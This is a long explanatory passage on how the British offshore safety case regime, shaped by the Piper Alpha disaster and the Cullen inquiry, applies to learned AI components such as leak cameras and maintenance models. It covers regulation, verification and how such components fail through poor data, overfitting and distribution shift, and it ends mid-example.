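# Adapting the offshore safety case to AI-enabled systems in safety-critical industries

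## Piper Alpha, the safety case and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, any company that runs an offshore oil or gas installation must write one and get a regulator to accept it. This duty goes back to the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and what went wrong there shaped much of the present regime. Safety cases were developed for steel, valves, pumps and the people who work them, and engineers have decades of experience of how those fail. Offshore installations and other hazardous plants can now also contain software whose behaviour nobody wrote out rule by rule, such as a camera system that learned to recognise a gas leak from thousands of example clips. Such software raises the question of how each part of an offshore safety case should change.

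### The accident of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha stood in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its operator, Occidental Petroleum, began producing oil there in December 1976 and two years later added plant to treat gas for export. Macleod and Richardson (2018) write in *Piper Alpha* that the conversion put the gas plant beside the control room and underneath the radio room and the living quarters. The original design treated fire as the worst case, and nobody effectively revisited it to allow for an explosion.

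The gas plant also produced condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane, which a pair of pumps injected into the oil export line. One pump ran while the other stood by. On 6 July pump A was out of service for work on its motor coupling, but that work had not started. Under a separate permit, fitters had removed pump A's pressure relief valve, which protects the pipework from bursting, and had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate that nobody then tested for leaks. Pump B tripped at about 21.45 and would not restart. The night shift knew that the coupling work had not begun, so it was reasonable to consider bringing pump A back into service, but they did not know that its relief valve was missing.

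They should have learned of it from the permit to work, the written authorisation for a maintenance job, which tells other workers what equipment is out of use. Suspended permits on Piper Alpha went to the safety office, not the control room, and staff filed them by trade, so the papers for two jobs on the same pump could be filed separately. Occidental's written procedure required maintenance and production staff to inspect the job together and sign off the permit at the end of the shift. Both groups were then busy with their own handovers, and maintenance staff habitually signed the form and left it in one office or the other. The lead production operators did not review suspended permits at their handover. The valve's normal position was some 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away from it. Nobody had locked pump A's isolation valves, which would have physically prevented the restart.

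At about 22.00 there was an explosion in the gas compression module. Most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the public inquiry could only establish the most likely account. In that account, as little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked past the plate in thirty seconds and ignited.

The blast broke a pipe in the next module, where oil began to burn. Piper Alpha had an extensive fire-water system, but it delivered no water. The crew routinely switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual start whenever divers were in the sea, for fear that a starting pump would suck a diver towards its inlet. Diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On other installations, crews overrode the automatic start only while a diver was working close to an inlet. After the explosion, smoke and flame kept everyone from reaching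 the pumps to start them by hand. Vielvoye (1990), who reported the inquiry's findings for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, writes that Occidental had kept to manual start despite a recommendation to change it, and that scale would have blocked a substantial number of the spray heads anyway. Water could not have put out the oil fires, but it might have cooled the steel enough to save the gas pipelines or at least delay their failure. In Macleod and Richardson's judgement, the platform was doomed once the first of those pipelines failed.

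Oil from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept that fire burning. Their pipelines joined Piper Alpha's on the way to shore, and the emergency shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's export line appears not to have closed tightly, so the oil ran back into the wreck. It pooled and burned directly under the gas lines. At about 22.20 the gas line from Tartan burst, releasing roughly 3 tonnes of gas a second at first. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00, by which time a second gas line had failed. Stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but venting the gas lines sooner almost certainly would not have, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas in time.

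The emergency plan relied on helicopters, but black smoke covered the helideck within about a minute of the first explosion. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea. The survivors escaped by climbing down ropes or jumping, some from more than 50 metres up. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died, bringing the death toll to 167.

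### What the Cullen inquiry concluded

The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 and said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990). The report criticised Occidental's managers for being too easily satisfied that the permit system worked and for taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that there were none.

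The government's inspectors did little better. They had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. In a passage that Vielvoye quotes, Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety. More inspectors and better guidance would have helped, but Cullen also doubted whether this kind of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety.

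Cullen also criticised the regulations themselves, which were largely prescriptive and specified the equipment and measures a platform had to have. He found many of them out of date with the technology and unduly restrictive, because they imposed solutions where they should have set objectives. He also saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety in the wider sense and that sound innovations would suffer. For example, a platform can satisfy a rule that requires fire pumps even when the pumps are set to manual, as Piper Alpha's were.

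Prescription has a better record in other settings. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) cites British regulations of 1965 that forbade using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Many people credited the regulations, together with active enforcement, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Unlike an offshore platform, a power press is a standard machine that can hurt someone in only a few ways. Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules, but proposed that the main regulations should otherwise state goals and leave companies to show how they meet them.

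The first of Lord Cullen's 106 recommendations was that the law should require an installation's operating company to submit a safety case for it to the regulator (reproduced in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations made in 1992 put this into effect. Nuclear plants already had to maintain a safety case as a condition of their licences, and onshore major-hazard sites had had to write safety reports since 1984.

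### The basic terms

The onshore reports of 1984 only had to supply certain information, whereas an offshore safety case has to demonstrate that the arrangements are adequate. For example, the operator of a gas platform might argue that the crew's shelter will keep out smoke and heat for longer than an evacuation takes. Barrell (1992) stressed this difference in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* as head of the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over from the Department of Energy as regulator.

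The value of a safety case depends on who uses it. In Wilkinson's experience the main benefit comes from preparing it, which is sometimes the first time a company has systematically analysed its own installation. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, complain that cases of 800 pages or more have become compliance documents with little value to the people offshore. The same case can be useful to the company during preparation and of little use offshore later. The complaint matters for new technology because a document written only to satisfy a regulator's checklist can omit whatever its writers do not understand.

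A major accident is an event such as a fire, explosion or loss of well control that kills or seriously injures people, or could readily do so. A large gas release that does not ignite can therefore be a major accident even if nobody is hurt, whereas the original 1992 definition covered fires, explosions and releases only where they involved death or serious injury. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) also apply the term to major structural damage that endangers people, failures of divers' life support, and major environmental incidents that result from most of these events. For most of these purposes, they treat an installation that normally has nobody on board as if it had a crew. They also include computer programs among the safety-critical elements, which are the parts of an installation whose failure could cause or contribute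 substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The dutyholder, which is the company legally responsible for the installation and its safety case, must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, the company may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Wilkinson reports that one offshore company, while preparing its safety case, discovered long runs of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves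 and spent some £6 million on modifications. Under the ALARP test, it could have avoided that expense only by proving that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A barrier is a technical, operational or organisational measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its harm. Piper Alpha's fire-water system was a technical barrier, and its permit system was an organisational one. Both had stopped working before the night of the accident.

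A safety case supports each claim with evidence and with an argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A dutyholder might claim that the fire pumps will start within thirty seconds of a confirmed fire, offer two years of test records as evidence, and argue that the records apply to a real fire because the pumps are kept in the same automatic mode in daily use as in the tests. On Piper Alpha that argument would have failed, however good the test records were, because the pumps had been switched to manual. Occidental's trust in its permit system had a similar flaw, since a lack of reported problems is evidence of safety only if people notice problems and report them. Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, using notations designed for the purpose.

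### What a learned component is

A conventional gas detector follows a rule that an engineer wrote. It measures the concentration of gas in the air and raises an alarm above a set level, perhaps a fifth of the concentration at which the gas could burn. Anyone who reads the rule can work out how the detector will respond to any concentration.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Suppose a company wants to spot leaks with a camera. Its engineers build a set of training data by collecting many thousands of images from the plant and labelling each one "leak" or "no leak". They then choose a mathematical formula that turns an image's pixel values into a score between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A training program runs the formula on the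 labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The formula with its final parameters is the model. On the platform, the model receives a new image and outputs a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

In symbols, the model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ stands for all the parameters. In its simplest form, training looks for the θ that minimises the average error over the n labelled examples:

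(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, and L measures the gap between score and label. The sum includes only the examples. For any other image, the output of the fitted formula is often right, because new images tend to resemble old ones, but nothing in the procedure fixes that output in advance. A small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take more than 10^24,000 forms, so the examples cover almost none of the possibilities.

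Engineers can specify that an alarm should sound whenever gas escapes. They train a component to recognise escaping gas because they cannot write a rule for which arrangements of pixels show it.

Ordinary software also has more possible inputs than anyone could test, but a written rule lets an engineer settle whole classes of input at once. The rule "alarm at 20 per cent or above" covers every possible reading, so the engineer only has to check the sensor, the wiring and the code. The owner of a trained model can inspect every parameter, and the model will normally give the same image the same score each time. Mathematicians can also prove narrow properties of some models. But for a model of any substantial size, nobody knows how to use the parameters to produce a short, reliable statement of what it will do across all the conditions on a working platform.

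### Where the offshore case loses its footing

In an offshore safety case, as Barrell described it, the company must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to make them as low as reasonably practicable. To do this, engineers must know how their equipment fails, as they do for a relief valve, which can stick shut, leak, or open at the wrong pressure. The industry has records of how often valves of that type fail in these ways, and a bench test will reveal most of these faults before the valve goes back into service. Engineers can use the failure rates to estimate the risk to the people on board. Barrell recommended such estimates as an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it.

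The camera system gives analysts much less to work with, because it has no list of moving parts from which to derive the ways it could miss a leak, and its errors depend more on what is in the picture than on age or wear. A good score on last summer's footage is evidence about last summer's conditions, and the dutyholder has to argue separately how far it holds in January fog. ALARP is also harder to demonstrate. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE expects dutyholders to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it further. That comparison requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

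Keeping learned components off the platform would not remove the difficulty, because under ALARP the dutyholder needs a reason to leave out any measure that would reduce risk at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate. If a camera would catch leaks that fixed detectors miss, the dutyholder has to weigh those leaks against the ones the crew might overlook because they trust the camera. The dutyholder has to do this without the failure records that make the same calculation routine for a valve.

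## How the offshore regime makes a safety case binding

In Britain a company may not run an offshore installation until a regulator has accepted its safety case. It then commits an offence if it departs from the safety procedures described in the case. The regulations contain no separate provisions for machine-learning components, so a company that installs one must apply rules written mainly for conventional plant.

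Ministers have rewritten those rules twice. The 1992 regulations required companies to resubmit every case for acceptance every three years. As Paterson (2011) explains in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, each round of resubmission seemed to achieve less than the one before, and the 2005 regulations replaced it with a thorough review at least every five years. The 2005 regulations also removed the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment, in which analysts calculate the likelihood and consequences of accidents. HSE wanted companies to choose a method that suited the problem, and managers to take responsibility for the result instead of leaving it to consultants.

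The 2005 regulations no longer required an explicit demonstration that risks were ALARP. According to HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, this did not lower the standard, because the case still had to show compliance with health and safety law, which contains the same test. The 2015 regulations implemented a European directive that followed the April 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and they extended the safety case to cover major environmental incidents. HSE notes that the 2005 regulations now apply only in internal waters, such as estuaries and sea lochs.

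### Writing the case

The dutyholder, who writes the safety case, is the operator of a production installation or the owner of any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the dutyholder must also show that it manages its contractors satisfactorily. A dutyholder that buys a trained model therefore remains responsible for it, and will need the supplier to disclose enough about the training data and tests to support the case.

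Well before submitting the safety case for a new production installation, the company sends the regulator a design notification. This describes the chosen design and the alternatives considered, and includes a first list of safety-critical elements with the performance required of each. The regulator comments on the notification but does not accept or reject it. A company that plans to rely on a learned component should put it on that first list, while the design is still easy to change.

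The finished case must describe the major hazards and their control, and demonstrate that the company's management system will keep the company within the law and that its audit arrangements are adequate. The schedules to the 2015 regulations add 24 headings of required information for a production installation, including the maximum number of people on board, the protection of the crew's refuge from smoke, and any limits for safe operation in the design specification. For a learned component, the dutyholder would have to extend those limits to the component's operating conditions, meaning the stated range of plant states, environments and uses for which the safety case holds. A leak camera's operating conditions might include a minimum visibility.

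HSE's assessors judge the case against 36 principles. They expect the company to explain its choice of risk assessment method and to allow for uncertainty in the results. If a defence depends on a person, the case must show that the person can perform the task reliably when needed, which would apply to whoever has to act on the camera's alarm. The offshore industry has typically treated an individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year as the most it can tolerate, and the ALARP test still applies below that level.

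HSE also put figures on that test. In its 2006 principles, it valued the prevention of one death at £1 million. Offshore companies typically multiplied this by six to reflect gross disproportion and the possibility of many deaths in one accident, and HSE regarded six as the minimum. The company divides a measure's cost over the life of the installation by the number of deaths the measure should prevent on average, and compares the result with £6 million.

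Suppose that a camera system costs £900,000 and engineers expect it to prevent 0.2 deaths, or one death for every five platforms that install it. The cost per death prevented is £4.5 million, which favours installation. But if the engineers can say only that it would prevent between 0.05 and 0.3 deaths, the cost per death could be anywhere from £3 million to £18 million, and the calculation would not show whether installation is justified. HSE advises caution with such calculations and expects a detailed explanation from any company that uses risk figures to reject a measure that good practice or engineering judgement supports. It also allows a multiplier above six for very novel designs. A company considering a learned component would therefore need to include its assumptions in the safety case along with the result.

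### Assessment and acceptance

The operator of a production installation must submit the case at least six months before operations begin, and the owner of a drilling rig at least three months before moving it into place. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator assess the case jointly as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the timetable for assessing a safety case. An assessment manager checks the submission and returns it within about 15 days if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then examine the parts in their fields. For a production installation, they have until about day 85 to raise formal objections, called assessment issues, and the company has until about day 104 to answer. The manager collects the specialists' findings and makes a recommendation. A separate decision maker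 then accepts or refuses the case by day 180. For a drilling rig or a material change to an existing case, the process takes about 90 days. A company can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands during the appeal.

In the regime's early years, assessors raised many points through formal notes, which produced a "plethora of paperwork", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. They later telephoned or met the company first, and used notes only for points that remained unresolved. They also found that some cases needed a clearer link between the hazards and the rest of the demonstration.

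A learned component would test that link, because several specialists would have an interest in it. HSE publishes assessment guides for more than a dozen subjects, including diving, fire and explosion, human factors, and electrical control and instrumentation, but none specifically for learned software. The dutyholder would have to give all these specialists one consistent account of which leaks the camera should find, what happens after it finds one, and what protects the crew if it misses one.

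### Safety-critical elements and their verification

Every dutyholder must keep a written record of the installation's safety-critical elements. Both the 2015 regulations and the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for the management of safety critical elements* (2020) include software in these elements. A camera installed to warn of gas leaks would normally qualify on its purpose alone, even if the conventional detectors stay in place. The case is less clear for a model used only for advice on when to service relief valves, and the dutyholder would have to judge whether bad advice could leave a valve unfit to work and so contribute substantially to an accident.

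Each element needs a performance standard, which states what it must do. Thompson and Taylor say the standard should cover functionality, availability, reliability, survivability and interconnectivity. For a camera, these might mean the leaks it must detect, the proportion of time it is in working order, how dependably it responds to a real leak, whether it keeps working after a fire starts, and its reliance on power and network connections. An engineer can state a shutdown valve's function in one sentence, for example that it must close within a certain number of seconds. The camera's standard would also have to specify the size and distance of the leak and the light and weather in which the camera must see it, because a detection rate means little without these conditions.

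The duty of independent verification requires the company to engage a competent outsider, the verifier, to examine whether these elements are suitable and remain in good repair. The verifier studies designs and certificates, watches or conducts tests, inspects work in progress and reports the findings. The company must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the list of critical elements or the verification scheme, and must consider them before it declares the list suitable in its submission. Nobody may verify work they were responsible for, so the team that trained a model could not act as its verifier. The company would have to find someone else who understood both machine learning and offshore plant.

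Independent verification differs from model verification, software engineers' term for testing the learned component itself. The verifier might examine those tests without repeating them all. In *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'*, guidance written for the 2005 regulations, HSE asks verifiers to look at enough evidence to be confident that the company's process would have delivered a relatively error-free element. That is a reasonable inference for a valve with sound drawings, materials certificates and test records. It is weaker for a learned component, because a careful team following a sensible process can still produce a model with errors that nobody anticipated. The verifier would therefore need to examine more of the model's actual results than practice with valves might suggest.

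HSE also expects the parties to keep questioning whether an element is still suitable as knowledge, technology or conditions of service change. A valve that has not corroded may still be unsuitable if the gas passing through it has changed. Similarly, an unchanged trained model may become unsuitable if the plant it monitors changes.

### Following the case

The dutyholder must consult the workforce's safety representatives when it prepares, reviews or revises the case, and summarise the consultation in the document. Paterson describes the stronger requirements of 2005 as an attempt to keep workers directly involved in the process. The company should consult the people who would respond to the camera's alarms, since they know where steam escapes and how often salt spray covers a lens. The dutyholder must also keep a copy of the current case on the installation and tell workers how to report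 safety concerns to the regulator in confidence.

Once a safety case is accepted, the company must follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. For example, if the case requires someone to patrol the plant whenever fog blocks the leak camera's view, the company must send the patrol. If an accepted case today specified fire pumps that start automatically, the company could be prosecuted for keeping them on manual, as Piper Alpha's crew did. The maximum penalty under the 2015 regulations is two years' imprisonment and a fine. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been against the interests of people's safety and there was too little time to revise the case.

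Each year, the regulator plans its visits to each dutyholder, and inspectors check a sample of the case against practice on the installation. With a learned component, they might ask whether the model in use is the version described in the case, and the dutyholder would need records to show this. The regulator can order revisions, suspend a case if it does not accept the revisions it ordered, or prohibit operation if it considers the protective measures insufficient. A dutyholder whose own activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must bring that risk back down, if necessary by stopping the activity, and report the measures within 24 hours. This could apply to a dutyholder that discovers a serious blind spot in a model it relies on. The dutyholder must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and revise it when appropriate, including after a material change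 to the installation.

### Australia and Norway

Australia's regime closely resembles Britain's. The operating company writes a stand-alone safety case, shows that it has reduced risks to ALARP and sets performance standards for the measures that control them. The regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), then decides whether to accept the case. NOPSEMA lacks the staff time to examine every aspect in depth, so it assesses samples in detail.

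The two countries' rules differ somewhat in scope. NOPSEMA's *Safety case content and level of detail* (2022) explains that a "major accident event" in Australia must have the potential to kill more than one person. In Britain, a fire that could kill a single worker can qualify. Licensed offshore pipelines need their own safety cases in Australia but not under Britain's 2005 regulations, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. A company that has made an argument about a learned component in one country could reuse much of it in the other, after checking which accidents and equipment the law there covers.

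Norway has no equivalent document for a regulator to accept. Its regulations set functional requirements, which state what a system or organisation must achieve, and the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) supervises how each company manages its risks. Companies still need Havtil's consent for some major steps, such as bringing a new installation into use. A company that installed a learned component would have to show through its own risk management that the component met these requirements, and be ready to defend that work when Havtil examined it.

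### Whether the regime reduced risk

In 1995 the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, published an interim evaluation of the regime. It estimated that the regime had cut the average individual risk offshore by about 70 per cent, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The evaluators worked from a sample of figures that the regulated operating companies had produced, so their estimate carries less weight than an independent count of deaths or injuries would.

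In 2006 Taf Powell, the head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in the foreword to the assessment principles that incident numbers had fallen as risk management improved. Powell believed the 1992 regulations and the supporting regime had played a significant part, but gave no figures there.

In the early 2000s, during work to reduce hydrocarbon releases, HSE inspectors became worried about the condition of ageing installations. HSE then examined how companies maintained the safety-critical elements on about 100 of them, and reported the results in 2007. According to Paterson, the main structures and the principal equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable order, but some pipes and valves were in decline. The quality of maintenance management varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and some companies struggled to keep track of defective or overdue equipment.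 By then the law required all these installations to have an accepted safety case and independent verification, but neither had guaranteed that the critical elements were in good condition.

*Post Implementation Review (PIR)* (Burger, 2019), HSE's official review of the 2015 regulations, drew on surveys, workshops and interviews with companies, safety representatives and inspectors. Most respondents considered the safety case the most effective way to manage major hazards offshore, although many saw only "minimal improvements" from the 2015 changes. Moving 320 installations to the new rules had cost about £43 million. The respondents know the industry well, but they also helped to build and run the system they were judging, and their opinions cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

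Accident counts would not easily show whether the regime had worked either, because disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are rare. Suppose each of 320 installations had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident every year. Over 30 years the expected number of disasters would be 0.96, and there would be a 38 per cent chance of seeing none. If a new regime halved the risk, that chance would rise to 62 per cent. Thirty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the regime had worked.

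Smaller gas releases happen often enough to count, but their number also depends on how much plant is operating and how readily crews report them. Several other things also changed at about the same time. HSE took over from the Department of Energy, goal-setting rules replaced prescriptive ones between 1995 and 1998, and companies had strong reasons of their own to spend money on safety after Piper Alpha. No comparable group of installations in British waters went without these changes. The regime plausibly reduced risk, since companies made modifications while preparing their cases, but nobody can confidently quantify its separate effect.

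### The American debate

The uncertainty mattered in the United States after Deepwater Horizon, when some observers proposed replacing detailed American rules with something like the British system. Paterson's account of Britain's earlier attempt at detailed rules supports that proposal. After the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing 13 people, Britain decided to write a prescriptive code for offshore safety. Parliament passed the enabling act in 1971, but officials didn't finish the regulations until 1980, and those on well control came last. Some of the largest North Sea platforms were already producing by then. Paterson concludes that a regulator who starts with less knowledge than the industry cannot expect to keep pace with its technology. Regulators writing detailed rules for learned components would face the same difficulty, probably more acutely.

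The legal scholar Rena Steinzor raised the opposite concern. BP, the oil company behind the Deepwater Horizon well, knew the safety case system from its work in the North Sea, and Steinzor suggested that this experience had contributed to the attitude to risk behind the disaster. A company that writes its own justification might come to treat acceptance as proof that its judgement is sound. Her suggestion is hard to test from one company and one accident, but HSE's findings on maintenance show that a company can have an accepted safety case and still have poor practices.

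Paterson thought those findings called for improvements to a basically sound approach, but he advised the United States to learn from Britain's experience without copying its whole system. The approach depends heavily on the regulator and the verifier knowing enough to challenge the company. If they don't, goal-setting rules leave the company to judge its own work. This is a particular danger with learned components because relatively few people understand both the software and the plant.

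### Length and box-ticking

Critics within the industry also worry about the safety case document itself. Thompson and Taylor put its length at 800 to 1,000 pages and call a box-ticking approach to the regulations "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous". They point out that the number of regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, and schedules from 8 to 14. That count is a crude measure, since some of the 41 cover matters such as appeals and penalties, which add nothing to a safety case. But Burger also heard that safety cases were still growing and becoming harder to use.

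Thompson and Taylor attribute much of the length of safety cases to the rule that a case must be self-contained. A process engineer assessing protection against excess pressure could reasonably ask for a dozen kinds of detail, from alarm settings to the sizing calculations for each relief valve, and every other specialist has a similar list. Some cases devote well over 100 pages to the management system. Companies may also have to cover workplace rules on windows, lavatories and room temperature. HSE lets companies refer to supporting documents, provided everything integral to the argument stays in the case.

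The two consultants want to keep the regime but refocus the safety case on safety-critical elements. The case would explain how the company identified its major hazards and critical elements, how it set performance standards, and how it maintains and verifies that performance. Most other detail would go in linked documents, perhaps in an online system that shows each reader the relevant parts. They also suggest a shorter "Light" version for the workforce. They offer no evidence that shorter cases prevent accidents, but people on a platform need to read a case to use it.

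The proposed shorter case, organised around critical elements, would suit a learned component in some respects, because the component's performance standard and test results would be near the front instead of scattered through several chapters. Linked documents would need firm version control, or a company could replace a model's test report after the regulator had accepted the case that relied on it. The case would also depend heavily on a complete list of critical elements. If the company regards a model as merely an aid to maintenance planning and leaves it off the list, the shorter document may contain nothing to prompt an assessor to ask about it.

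## How a learned component can contribute to a major accident

A learned component can contribute to a major accident without controlling any equipment. For example, a maintenance model might predict that a corroded pipe can wait another year for inspection, and the pipe might burst in the meantime. To identify such risks in advance, a dutyholder has to know where its installation contains learned components, which decisions depend on their output, and how that output can be wrong.

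### Where industry uses AI

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, which HSE gathered from its own staff and from an anonymous survey in late 2024. Health and safety management made up 26 per cent of the uses, control of plant or equipment 21 per cent, monitoring of people at work 16 per cent and maintenance systems under 4 per cent. The remaining third fitted none of these categories. Under a finer classification, a quarter of the uses involved generating documents such as risk assessments. Another 6 per cent were drone inspections, mostly in hard-to-reach places such as quarries and the upper decks of offshore platforms.

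These percentages are a poor guide to how common each use is, because HSE recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and sorted the entries with a program that was right about 85 per cent of the time. They also don't show how large each system is. The Norwegian energy company Equinor monitors over 700 machines through 24,000 sensors, and a system of that size might appear in HSE's database as a single entry.

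Some companies may not know that they have bought a learned component. Nearly a quarter of the computer vision entries listed the type of technology as "don't know". HSE's researchers suspect that buyers often install camera systems without realising that these contain trained models. A dutyholder may have to question its suppliers before it can list the components it needs to study.

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, have seen companies in the offshore industry use or develop inspection robots, aerial and underwater drones, image recognition for corrosion, automated cranes and several kinds of drilling software. Most of these systems advise engineers or the crew. Some automated drilling systems adjust the process themselves under human supervision, and a few underwater robots inspect equipment without supervision.

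### Advice, control and safety functions

Havtil commissioned the assurance company DNV to review the risks of AI in Norway's petroleum industry. The resulting report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes systems by what they do. A safety function brings the plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises, as emergency shutdown does. A control function keeps a process running as intended, for instance by adjusting valves or moving a crane. An advisory system gives people information or recommendations and leaves the action to them.

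DNV does not expect AI to enter safety functions soon. These functions have fairly simple logic, and the standards for their software are so strict that a company would struggle to justify the extra complexity of AI. A company might eventually add a learned component to trigger a safety function that only a person can trigger today.

Control functions face less strict requirements because Norway's offshore rules assume that they will sometimes fail and that independent barriers will then protect people. Suppliers can choose most of the methods they use to develop these functions. In return, the standards require analysts to assume that a control function not built to a safety standard will develop a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years.

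Advisory systems have few established standards. DNV nevertheless counts them as safety-related, along with planning and condition-monitoring systems, because wrong information can lead people to make decisions that result in an accident. A driller who trusts a wrong recommendation may fail to use an emergency function, and a maintenance planner may postpone a repair that a pump needs. In either case, the advisory software may have no electrical connection to the equipment.

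DNV's category is so broad that it could include an ordinary spreadsheet. Under British law, verification duties apply only to the narrower group of safety-critical elements. The broad category works better as a starting list for hazard identification, because a company can't judge whether an advisory system is safety-critical until it has traced how bad advice could lead to an accident.

### How learned components fail

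Like any other software, a learned component can fail because of programming errors or broken hardware. It can also fail because of its data or training.

A learned component's training data may leave out the conditions that matter most. Markussen and colleagues point out that companies often have plenty of data on normal operation and very little on faults and accidents. Suppose only 50 of a leak camera's 100,000 training images show a leak. A model that classified every image as "no leak" would be right on 99.95 per cent of them, and unless the engineers give the leaks extra weight, missing all 50 adds very little to the average error that training minimises. Wrong labels do similar damage. If labellers marked the first faint wisps of each release as "no leak", the camera would raise the alarm only once the plume was large, leaving the crew less time to isolate the pipe before the gas reached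 an ignition source.

A model overfits when it matches accidental details of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. For example, a company might have vibration records from only six compressors whose bearings failed. A model with thousands of parameters can fit the peculiarities of those six machines almost perfectly and then give no warning when the bearing in a seventh compressor wears. The wear eventually lets the shaft shift and damage a seal, and the compressor releases gas at high pressure. Tests on other recordings from the same six machines would probably not reveal the problem, because those recordings share the same peculiarities.

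Even a model without these faults can fail through distribution shift, a difference between its training or test data and the data it meets in use. For example, drilling crews watch for a kick, an inflow of fluid from the rock into the well, which can become a blowout if nobody stops it. One sign of a kick is that more drilling fluid comes out of the well than the pumps send down. Gas dissolves in oil-based drilling fluid, so this sign can be faint until the gas is close to the surface. A kick detector trained on wells drilled with water-based fluid could therefore raise the alarm dangerously late in its first well with oil-based fluid, even if it had worked well until then.

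Shift can also build up slowly, so that a model degrades over time although nobody has altered it. Suppose an ageing field begins to produce more sand, which wears out valves faster than a maintenance model's training records would suggest. The model still recommends testing a shutdown valve every three years instead of every year. If the valve develops hidden faults at a constant rate of λ a year and the crew tests it every T years, its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called upon, is roughly:

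λ × T / 2

With λ at 0.02, moving from yearly to three-yearly tests raises that probability from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If the sand has also doubled λ, it rises to about 6 per cent. During a fire, that valve may be what stops oil or gas from feeding it. Fewer tests also find fewer faults, so retraining the model on the company's own maintenance records could make its advice still more optimistic.

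Many of these errors produce no alarm. A conventional gas detector with a broken circuit usually sends a signal outside its normal range, which the control room can recognise as a fault. A learned component can give an ordinary-looking answer in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and Markussen and colleagues warn that the crew may get no alert. The model's confidence score is not a reliable safeguard, because a score of 0.98 does not mean the model is right 98 per cent of the time in unfamiliar conditions. On the first day that scaffolding stands beside the process deck, an automated crane might wrongly judge a path to be clear, with a high score, then swing its load into a gas pipe and break it.

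Some models can give different outputs for the same input. Language models commonly do, because they choose each next word partly at random. Suppose a company uses a language model to draft instructions for isolating pumps before maintenance, and the model leaves out a vital valve in 1 draft out of 200. A reviewer who checked 20 drafts would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the crew later followed a faulty draft, they could open a pump that still contained condensate under pressure. DNV expects drafting procedures to be among the industry's first uses of AI, and worries that human checking may become too weak.

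Two systems can also fail together because they share data. Colin Chambers, an HSE scientist who also worked on the survey, gives an example in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025). The navigation model in a self-driving factory vehicle makes a dangerous error once every ten years. Four layers of protection stand between that error and a collision. Three fail 1 time in 10, and the fourth fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years.

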